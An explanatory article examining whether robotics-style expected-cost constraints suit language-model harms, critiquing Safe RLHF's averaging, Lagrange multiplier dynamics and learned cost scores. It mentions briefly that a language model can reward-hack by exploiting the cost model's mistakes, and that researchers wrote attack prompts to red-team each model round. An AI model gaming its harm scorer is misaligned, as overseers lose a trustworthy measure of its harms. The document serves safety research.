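# Whether expected-cost constraints from robotic safe reinforcement learning fit language-model harms

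## Expected-cost limits and why robotics uses them

Safe reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error and must not do too much harm, either while they learn or afterwards. Much of the work is on robots, most of them simulated, and the usual safety requirement is that the robot's expected total of collisions or other unwanted events, averaged over many runs, stays below a chosen number. In 2023, researchers at Peking University applied the same kind of limit to language models. Their method, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a threshold. But a robot that brushes against a table leg a few times an hour is very different from a chatbot that answers almost everyone harmlessly and, once in a million conversations, gives somebody usable instructions for making a poison. Whether one kind of limit suits both depends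 on what the limit requires and why roboticists adopted it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each step a robot is in some state, described by its position, speed and other sensor readings, and takes an action. A policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that measures progress on its task. An episode is one run from start to finish. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving from one state to the next, form a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

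A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a second number to every step: a cost, which stands for harm, so that higher is worse. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the limit on it this way:

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode it generates, $C$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and landing in $s_{t+1}$, and $d$ is the threshold. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random, including the robot's own choices. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy the inequality.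 A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own threshold.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room, each collision adds 1 to the cost, nothing is discounted, and the limit is $d=2$. In four runs the robot collides 0, 1, 1 and 6 times. If these runs are representative, the policy's expected cost is 2, so it passes. A policy with exactly 2 collisions in every run also passes. A policy with 3 collisions in every run fails, even though its worst run has half as many collisions as the first policy's worst run.

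The formalism predates its use in robotics, which is now the usual example. Most of this literature cites Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low loss probabilities and high throughput. The book's worked example is a queue with one server. Limiting an average makes sense there because one slow packet does no lasting harm, and a network operator who keeps the average delay low gives customers most of what they want.

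### What makes the average convenient

The main mathematical attraction is that expected cost is linear in how often the robot visits each state. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure, and *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses them to express the expected cost of an episode. In the simplest case that cost is

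$$\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

If the robot rushes through a narrow doorway three times per run on average, and each rush causes 0.2 collisions on average, the doorway contributes 0.6 expected collisions per run. Twice as many rushes would contribute 1.2. Expected cost is linear in these visits, but *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out that it is not linear in the policy itself, since a different choice in one state also changes which states come later. Rewriting the problem in terms of visits turns it into a linear program, which standard software can solve. The program maximises a weighted sum of visits, subject to linear conditions. One set of conditions makes the visits consistent with how the world moves from state to state, and the cost limit is one more inequality.

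*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the last step, which is to recover the policy from the linear program's solution. The probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the visits to the state. The program takes the distribution of starting states as a fixed input, so it ensures that the policy meets the limit only when episodes start from that distribution.

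*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, because the problem is a linear program, it also has strong duality under a mild condition (roughly, some policy must meet the limit with room to spare). This means there is a weight on cost, called the shadow price, at which the best achievable value of reward minus weighted cost, plus the weight times the limit, equals the best reward achievable under the limit. The survey also reports a proof that this equality holds even when the objective is not convex in the policy's parameters, as happens with neural networks. The proof shows that such a weight exists, but not that a particular training run will find it.

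For practitioners the more important point is probably that ordinary reinforcement learning can already estimate the quantity. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the popularity of the expected total in just this way: it has the same structure as the expected total reward. An engineer can take an existing algorithm, feed it the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjust $\lambda$ as training goes on:

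$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the measured average cost exceeds $d$, so the learner puts more emphasis on reducing cost, and it falls when the average drops below $d$.

Achiam and colleagues tested a fixed penalty weight in place of a constraint on a simulated four-legged robot, which was rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay within a region narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1 the robot ran up massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, conclude that in general a designer cannot translate a safety specification into the correct weight before training. A threshold is easier to state.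 They add that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which further reductions in cost no longer make the system usefully safer. That seems right for scuffed furniture, but for serious injuries it is hard to name such a point other than zero.

Other kinds of limit give up some of this convenience. Take a limit on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues describe this problem as quite challenging to solve directly, and most of the work they review relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One of the approximations is itself an average, because

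$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe state})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe states}]$$

If the expected number of unsafe states per episode is at most 0.01, then at most one episode in a hundred contains any. So a limit on the average also usefully limits the probability of an unsafe episode, provided that the cost is a plain count and the threshold is well below 1. With a threshold of 25, the same reasoning shows only that the probability is at most 25, which is true of any probability.

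### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, brought expected-cost limits to neural-network policies with a guarantee attached. Methods that adjust $\lambda$ gradually promise to meet the limit only once training has converged, and along the way the policy may violate it badly. CPO instead solves a small constrained problem at every update. It keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a "trust region" of size $\delta$, and computes the weight on cost from scratch each time. Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update satisfies

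$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any single state. This is a worst case and a loose one: at $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900. It is also a bound on the average. It places no limit on the cost of any particular episode.

The experiments simulated a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The robot had to stay inside a safe zone while running in a circle in one task, and avoid bombs while gathering apples in the other. CPO held the measured cost close to the limit throughout training, while the gradual method overshot and undershot it. CPO's result was partly due to a safety margin that Achiam and colleagues added to the cost in most of the tasks. This margin was a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter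 an unsafe state.

Two years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released a benchmark, Safety Gym. In its 18 simulated environments, a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

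Safety Gym lets users set the threshold. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps. The vases and hazard zones are stand-ins, and the purpose was to compare algorithms, so this limit doesn't conflict with the abstract's statement that robots working with people should never injure them while exploring. Frequent small costs are ideal for such a comparison. Each update for the two simpler robots drew on 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes. A policy at the limit produces about 750 unsafe steps in such a batch, enough for a usable average. A harm that occurs once in ten million steps would occur about once in the whole training run.

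The results reversed the earlier ranking. Ray and colleagues scaled every score so that PPO, a common algorithm with no safety limit, gets 1.0 for return (total reward) and 1.0 for the amount by which its cost exceeds the threshold. Averaged over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each, the scores at the end of training were:

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
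| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit in nearly every environment, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. The plain multiplier methods, built on PPO and its older relative TRPO, more or less respected the limit but earned much less reward. On the four-legged robot, the PPO version earned essentially none. So a proof about expected cost did not carry over to harder environments, even in simulation, where the software could count the cost exactly.

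### Robotics never relied on averages alone

Roboticists have long had stricter requirements available than the CMDP, which they rank near the bottom. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety guarantees into three levels. They use a constraint function $c$ that is zero or negative whenever the robot is safe.

- Level III, hard constraints: $c\le 0$ at every step, without exception.
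- Level II, probabilistic constraints: $\Pr(c\le 0)\ge p$ at every step, for a chosen probability $p$.
- Level I, soft constraints: the system only encourages safety, either through a penalty for violations or through a limit on the expected total over a run.

The CMDP's constraint belongs to Level I. Brunke and colleagues note that real systems often mix the levels, for example by putting a hard limit on what the motors may do and a soft one on where the robot may go. Classical robust control, which provides hard guarantees, has to allow for the worst disturbance in a specified set, and this caution usually leads to poor performance.

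The case for hard limits is easiest to see in driving and manipulation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. No record of careful handling makes up for letting go in mid-air, and the failure is irreversible. Avoiding collisions in a self-driving car has the same character. Their state-wise constraint replaces the expected sum with a condition on every transition that the policy can produce:

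$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w$$

Nothing is averaged over steps or episodes, so a safe moment cannot offset a dangerous one. But the methods that Zhao and colleagues list as guaranteeing safety during training assume some knowledge of the system, such as its equations of motion, a faithful simulator, or limits on how abruptly it can change. Methods that drop these assumptions mostly lose the guarantee.

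In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) consider it natural to measure cost over a whole trajectory in some applications, such as motion planning and resource allocation. Joint wear and battery use add up over a run, so a cumulative limit constrains the total that an engineer cares about.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, then ran them outside the simulator. They limited the average speed of the feet at the moment of contact, since some sliding is unavoidable on slippery ground and the aim is to keep it low. For joint torque, and for contact between the ground and any part of the body other than the feet, they used a probability limit set close to zero. They would have preferred exactly zero, but found that hard to satisfy with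 a policy that chooses its actions partly at random. The optimiser treated both kinds of limit as an expected discounted sum. A per-step limit $D$ became a total of $D/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ a 0.1% chance of bad contact per step becomes a threshold of 0.1. The two kinds differed in what Kim and colleagues chose to count and how low they set the limit. Their main claim was about convenience more than safety, since with constraints they had to tune three reward terms, while such controllers often need ten or more.

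Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object more directly to the expected total, arguing that it fails to distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose a new measure of safety during training, based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. In their illustration, two simulated paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. The measure usefully separates long violations from brief ones, but it cannot single out a severe harm that lasts only one step, so it solves only part of the problem they raise.

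An expected total can account for severity if worse harms are given higher costs, but it then becomes hard to estimate when those harms are rare. If a bump costs 1 and an injury costs 10,000, a limit of 1 per episode allows at most one injury in 10,000 episodes on average. A policy that causes one injury per 1,000 episodes is ten times too dangerous, yet about 97% of 30-episode batches would contain no injury, and the learner would record a cost of zero. In the remaining batches, the measured average would jump to at least 333, and the multiplier would rise sharply too. The average therefore loses its main practical advantage, which was that a modest sample could estimate it.

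### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ray and colleagues thought expected-cost limits would spread beyond robots. Their examples of systems with safety requirements include a question-answering system that must not mislead people about medical emergencies. They also argued that techniques for learning reward functions from human data could learn cost functions just as well. Safe RLHF does roughly that, and it builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for tuning language models.

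The procedure starts from a language model that can already write fluent answers. Given a prompt $x$, the text that a user supplies, the model produces a response $y$. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such preference comparisons, engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives every prompt and response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual training rule sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

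$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that leads by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now in the role of the policy, to produce responses with high scores. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was trained on, and the policy can drift towards strange responses that score well and read badly. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

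$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The second term, averaged over responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength.

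In robotics terms, a language model's prompt is the starting state, its whole response can count as a single action, and the episode ends after one step. The sum over time in the CMDP formula then has only one term. An expected-cost constraint on the model averages over responses and over the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is the prompts, and their frequencies, that the developers chose for training.

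## How Safe RLHF replaced a limit on every response with a limit on the average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Peking University, starts by requiring every response to every prompt to be harmless, then loosens this to a limit on the average so that a model can be trained to meet it. Besides the reward model $R$, it uses a cost model $C$, also trained on human judgements, which gives positive numbers to responses it classes as harmful and negative numbers to those it classes as safe.

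### From every response to the average

Their first objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi_\theta \text{ can give}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled responses. Only the reward is averaged. The limit on cost is a per-response constraint, the counterpart of the state-wise limit that Zhao and colleagues describe for robots. A single response with a cost of 0.1 breaks it, however good the other million are.

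Dai and colleagues say, without elaborating, that guaranteeing this for all potential responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its output layer normally gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible string therefore has some chance of appearing, including the harmful ones, so the constraint, read literally, rules out every ordinary language model. A looser reading, which ignores responses too unlikely to matter, is still hard to train for, because training only scores the responses that the model happens to produce. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, state the same strict problem and set it aside for much the same reason.

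As the origin of the strict objective, Dai and colleagues cite a 2017 journal article, first posted in 2015, whose limits are actually weaker. In it, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, study two kinds of constraint. One limits the average cost within a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The other is a chance constraint,

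$$\Pr(\text{total cost}\ge a)\le b$$

with $b$ strictly between 0 and 1. Both tolerate some bad outcomes. The strict objective is roughly what remains of the chance constraint when $b$ shrinks to zero, a case that Chow and colleagues exclude.

The difficulty of limiting every response is not enough to justify limiting the average, because other limits on bad outcomes lie between the two. Chow and colleagues had already trained policies under two of these intermediate limits, using a Lagrange multiplier as Safe RLHF does. They tested their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on recommending advertisements, both far smaller problems than training a language model, so their results don't show that tail limits would have worked for chatbots in 2023.

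The average is nevertheless what Dai and colleagues choose. They define

$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right],\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]+d$$

with both averages taken over prompts and sampled responses, and then solve

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0$$

The average cost must be at most $-d$. With $d=3$, for example, responses must score on average at least 3 points below the line between safe and harmful. The paper calls this a surrogate objective. Its conference slides, titled *Safe RLHF* (2024), call it a relaxed problem and describe $d$ as a way to "overshoot the constraint".

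Safe RLHF introduces $d$ to control the probability of harmful responses, but $d$ controls it only loosely. Markov's inequality turns a limit on the average cost into a limit on the probability of harm, but it requires costs that are never negative. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones, an effect known as safety compensation. Suppose that no response scores below $-10$ and the average can be at most $-3$. Adding 10 to every cost makes them all non-negative and raises the limit on the average to 7. Harmful responses, which scored above 0, now score above 10, so they can make up at most 70% of all responses. A model can come close to that share and still meet the limit. If 69% of its responses originally scored just above 0 and the other 31% scored $-10$, the average would be about $-3.1$. If costs have no lower bound, the limit on the average gives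 no useful bound on the share of harmful responses.

With real costs, a larger $d$ will probably lower the whole distribution in most cases, and so reduce the share of harmful responses. But somebody who wants at most 1% of responses to be harmful can't calculate the right $d$ from the formula. They have to train a model and count its harmful responses.

The surrogate, a limit on expected cost, has become the standard way to state Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents the method with this constraint, then lists later methods that replace it with a high-confidence guarantee or a limit on the whole cost distribution. Du and colleagues keep the limit on expected cost, and they too call it a relaxation.

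### The training loop

Strict or relaxed, a constraint still has to become something that gradient-based training can optimise. Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

The relaxed constraint needs only one multiplier, $\lambda$, while the strict version would need a separate one for every combination of prompt and response. However, the same $\lambda$ applies to every response, whether or not it contributed to breaking the limit.

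Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier:

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts. Each graphics card handles 16 prompts and generates two responses to each, with the sampling made somewhat more random than the model's own probabilities.
2. The reward model and the cost model each score every finished response. The KL penalty applies to each token along the way.
3. The program updates a moving average of the costs and adds $d$, which gives an estimate of $J_C$.
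4. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimate is positive and lowers it if the estimate is negative.
5. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments, adjusts the language model to favour responses with a better combination of reward and cost.

Apart from PPO's own machinery and a term that keeps the model close to its original instruction data, the quantity that step 5 tries to increase is

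$$\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda\,C(y,x)}{1+\lambda}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the first term into a weighted average. At $\lambda=1$, helpfulness and harmlessness each get half the weight, and at $\lambda=5$, harmlessness gets five sixths. The division also keeps a large $\lambda$ from making the updates very large.

The rule for the multiplier is

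$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Suppose that $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.04$, and the estimate of $J_C$ is $+2$. With $d=3$, the average cost is $-1$, which is on the safe side of zero but above the required $-3$. The logarithm of $\lambda$ starts at 0 and increases by $0.04\times1\times2=0.08$, so $\lambda$ rises to about 1.083. The weight on harmlessness rises from 50% to 52%.

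Suppose the next estimate is $-2$, which corresponds to an average cost of $-5$. The logarithm of $\lambda$ changes by $0.04\times1.083\times(-2)\approx-0.087$, to about $-0.007$, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.993. This is slightly below its starting value because the step size grows with the current $\lambda$, which was larger for the second step.

Roboticists would recognise nearly all of this. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a code library for safe reinforcement learning, describes the same procedure, including the division by the multiplier plus one. Safe RLHF differs in what it measures, replacing a count of collisions over an episode of 1,000 steps with a neural network's score for one answer.

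### What happens once the average passes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint. When the multiplier falls during language-model training, it falls for the remaining harmful responses as well as for the safe ones.

If $J_C$ stays at $-2$ in the example above, $\lambda$ drops from 1 to about 0.2 over the next 50 updates. Consider a prompt with two plausible answers. The safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-3$. The harmful one is more complete, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Their combined scores, $R-\lambda C$, are:

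| Multiplier | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| $\lambda=0.4$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| $\lambda=0.2$ | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Below 0.4, training favours the harmful answer. How strongly depends on the KL penalty. Du and colleagues give the best policy for a fixed multiplier: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{R-\lambda C}{\beta}\right)$$

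and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Dai and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.1. Even after their division by $1+\lambda$, a one-point lead at $\lambda=0.2$ multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 4,000, compared with the reference model. Actual training stops well before that optimum, so the shift would be more gradual, but this is the direction in which it pushes.

If many prompts were like this one, the average cost would rise back above the limit and $\lambda$ would increase. But if only one prompt in ten thousand is like this, switching from the safe answer to the harmful one adds 0.0005 to the average cost. That is too small to show up in the moving average, so $\lambda$ will keep falling.

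Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of its penalty multiplier, $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ never quite reaches zero. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the multiplier with the policy held fixed, and finds that the exact solution is no penalty at all while average cost is within the limit. The penalty switches on only after a violation, and it can lag behind the policy when cost estimates are delayed. A moving average is one source of delay, and the logarithmic rule adds another because a small multiplier recovers slowly. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, a cost estimate of $+2$ raises it by about 0.003 per update at first, and returning to 1 takes roughly 50 updates. Dai and colleagues say that changes in harm affect $\lambda$ rapidly, but this is true only when $\lambda$ is already fairly large.

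Safe RLHF treats the falling multiplier as a merit, and its argument is good for the harms it mostly considers. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, so training that keeps pushing costs down after the model is safe enough will sacrifice helpfulness for little gain. Pushing too hard also makes reward hacking more likely, in which the language model learns to exploit the cost model's mistakes. This argument assumes that a model is safe enough once its average cost is low enough. That threshold is close to the saturation point that Ray and colleagues expected safety requirements to have, and it suits mild rudeness or clumsy stereotyping much better than working instructions for a poison.

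### Three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

In 2023, Dai and colleagues ran the experiment on a model that was small even for its time, their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt, which left plenty of room to improve. They ran the whole procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new responses, had crowdworkers label them, trained a new reward model and cost model, and fine-tuned the language model under the constraint. Each round's starting model was also its reference model, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not across all three.

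| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost ($-d$) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size ($\alpha$) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Training prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Safety-related prompts classed as already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |

The limit of 0 in the first round was lenient. If costs are spread evenly around their average, it allows half of all responses to be harmful. Alpaca-7B began roughly there, with its responses to the evaluation prompts falling almost equally on either side of zero. But the choice of prompts made the limit more demanding than it looks. In every round, about 70% or more of the prompts concerned safety, including some that the researchers wrote in rounds two and three to attack the current model. An average of $-3$ is harder to meet on these prompts than on everyday questions.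 Prompts classed as solved, whose share grew from 7% in the first round to 45% in the third, presumably had low costs that made the average easier to meet.

The overall improvement was large. On the evaluation set, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Helpfulness rose as well, which matters because a model can easily cut harm by refusing to answer. Dai and colleagues measured both qualities with Elo scores, the rating system from chess, calculated from pairwise comparisons of the models' answers. The gains of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B were:

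| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human results correspond to judges preferring Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

A rate of 2.45% is about one harmful response in 41, on prompts that mostly invite harm. Dai and colleagues report that the model was already sufficiently safe in the third round, so training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it. A falling multiplier would have this effect. The remaining harmful responses may have been hard to remove in any case, but by then training also put little weight on removing them.

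To test whether an adjustable multiplier was worth using, Dai and colleagues also trained models on $R-\nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. According to the preprint (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 judged these models by comparing their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Models with weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved in either helpfulness or harmlessness but got worse in the other. Those with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but were still worse than Safe RLHF on both.

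This is decent evidence that the adjustable multiplier is convenient in practice, but weaker evidence that it achieves something no fixed weight could. Under the duality result for constrained problems, some fixed weight should lead to the same best policy as the constraint if training runs to the optimum. So either the right weight lay between the values tested, or changing the weight during training helps a run that stops early. The second is plausible, since the researchers stopped early on purpose. For every method, they compared checkpoints from different stages of training, using a small human evaluation and an extra pair of scoring models, and kept one that looked well trained but not over-optimised. The 2.45% therefore resulted from the constraint, three rounds of fresh data and a good deal of human selection.

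The Safe RLHF team also built its own evaluation set, because it found no existing one that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. The set combined prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that had been kept out of training, and a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. Keeping prompts out of training guards against memorised answers. But the same team chose the categories and wrote the attacks for both training and testing, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle attacks the team hadn't thought of.

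Dai and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that every test consisted of a single prompt and a single response. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later recast the problem as a constraint over a continuing series of interactions, because people keep talking to a model after its first answer.

The harmful share also counts an insult and a usable plan for a murder equally, so the fall from 53.08% to 2.45% doesn't show whether the worst responses were removed first or left almost untouched. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a version of the method for models that also handle images, had annotators grade harm as minor, moderate or severe, which at least makes the difference measurable.

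The experiment also did not measure the tail of the cost distribution. Dai and colleagues plotted the costs of each model's responses to the evaluation prompts, but they generated those responses by taking the most probable token at every step, which gives one typical answer per prompt. A harmful answer that the model would give once in a thousand tries would not appear in the plot, although the constraint's average is supposed to include it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the finished model is to meet even its limit on average cost.

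## What the learned harm score measures

Even a guaranteed limit on average cost applies only to the numbers being averaged. In Safety Gym, an average cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps per episode. This count ignores how bad each interaction was, but it is accurate, and zero means no unsafe steps occurred. In Safe RLHF, the cost is a positive or negative score from a neural network with 7 billion parameters, as large as the language model it scores. The meaning of an average of −3 depends on how the network learned to assign scores, because the score isn't a count of events.

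### How the cost model learns

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers check each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, weapons and drugs, terrorism, child abuse, and controversial political topics. The workers labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by how harmless they were and, separately, by how helpful they were.

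The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the combined label. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

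where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first part, the pairwise term, is the reward model's training rule with "more harmful" in place of "better". It shrinks as the more harmful response's score rises above the other's. The second part, the classification term, pushes responses labelled harmful above zero and responses labelled safe below it. Dai and colleagues connect the two by imagining a virtual response that lies exactly on the border and scores zero. Labelling a response harmful then amounts to ranking it above the virtual one.

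Suppose a harmful response scores 1 and a safe one scores −1. The pairwise term contributes 0.13 to the loss and the classification term 0.63. If both scores rise by 3, the pairwise term doesn't change, because the gap is still 2. But the safe response now scores 2, and a positive score classifies it as harmful, so the classification term grows to 2.14.

Safe RLHF uses one cost for all categories of harm, and its combined label doesn't record which category a response falls under. Help with a terrorist attack and a risky remark about a divisive political topic both count as $+1$. A developer could in principle train a separate cost model for each category and set a much lower limit for terrorism than for politics.

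### Agreement is not severity

If a share $p$ of annotators would label a response harmful, the score that minimises the classification term by itself is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is known as the log-odds. A crude insult that 99% of annotators call harmful would score 4.6. Cleaning advice that produces a toxic gas, which only 60% of annotators notice, would score 0.4, although the gas could kill somebody. The score reflects how reliably people tell a response apart from safe ones. The pairwise term has the same property: a lead of 2 means that about 88% of annotators would pick the first response as worse, whether it is slightly worse or catastrophically so.

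The score reflects severity to some extent, since the workers ranked responses by harm and serious harms are often obvious. But they compared only responses to the same prompt, so nobody had to decide whether an insult was worse than a recipe for poison. Only pairs with two harmful responses give direct information about which harm is worse. In the first round, 13,687 of the 31,335 comparisons (44%) were of this kind. By the third round, only 1,973 of 33,300 (6%) were, because the language model had become safer, and 83% of the comparisons were between two safe responses.

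A score learned from rankings is not a probability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), uses such as safety gating, where a system blocks responses that score above a threshold, need an extra calibration step. Safe RLHF's classification term gives individual scores some meaning, but the pairwise term shifts them away from true log-odds.

Even if the scores were exact log-odds, their average would be a strange quantity to limit. An average of −3 would mean that the geometric mean of the odds of a harmful label was about 1 to 20. Lowering one response's score from −8 to −12 would reduce the average as much as lowering another's from 2 to −2. The first change would reduce the probability of a harmful label from 0.03% to 0.0006%, which hardly matters, while the second would reduce it from 88% to 12%. Averaging calibrated probabilities would be more useful because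 it would give the expected share of responses that annotators would call harmful, though it would still treat the insult and the poison alike.

To represent damage, the cost would have to look more like this:

$$\text{cost}(x,y)=\sum_h \Pr(h\mid x,y)\,D(h)$$

Here $h$ ranges over the possible consequences of the response, and $D(h)$ is how bad each one is. If an insult upsets its reader with probability 0.9 and this counts as 1, its expected harm is 0.9. If the cleaning advice kills someone once in 10,000 readings and a death counts as 1,000,000, its expected harm is 100. This reverses their order under log-odds.

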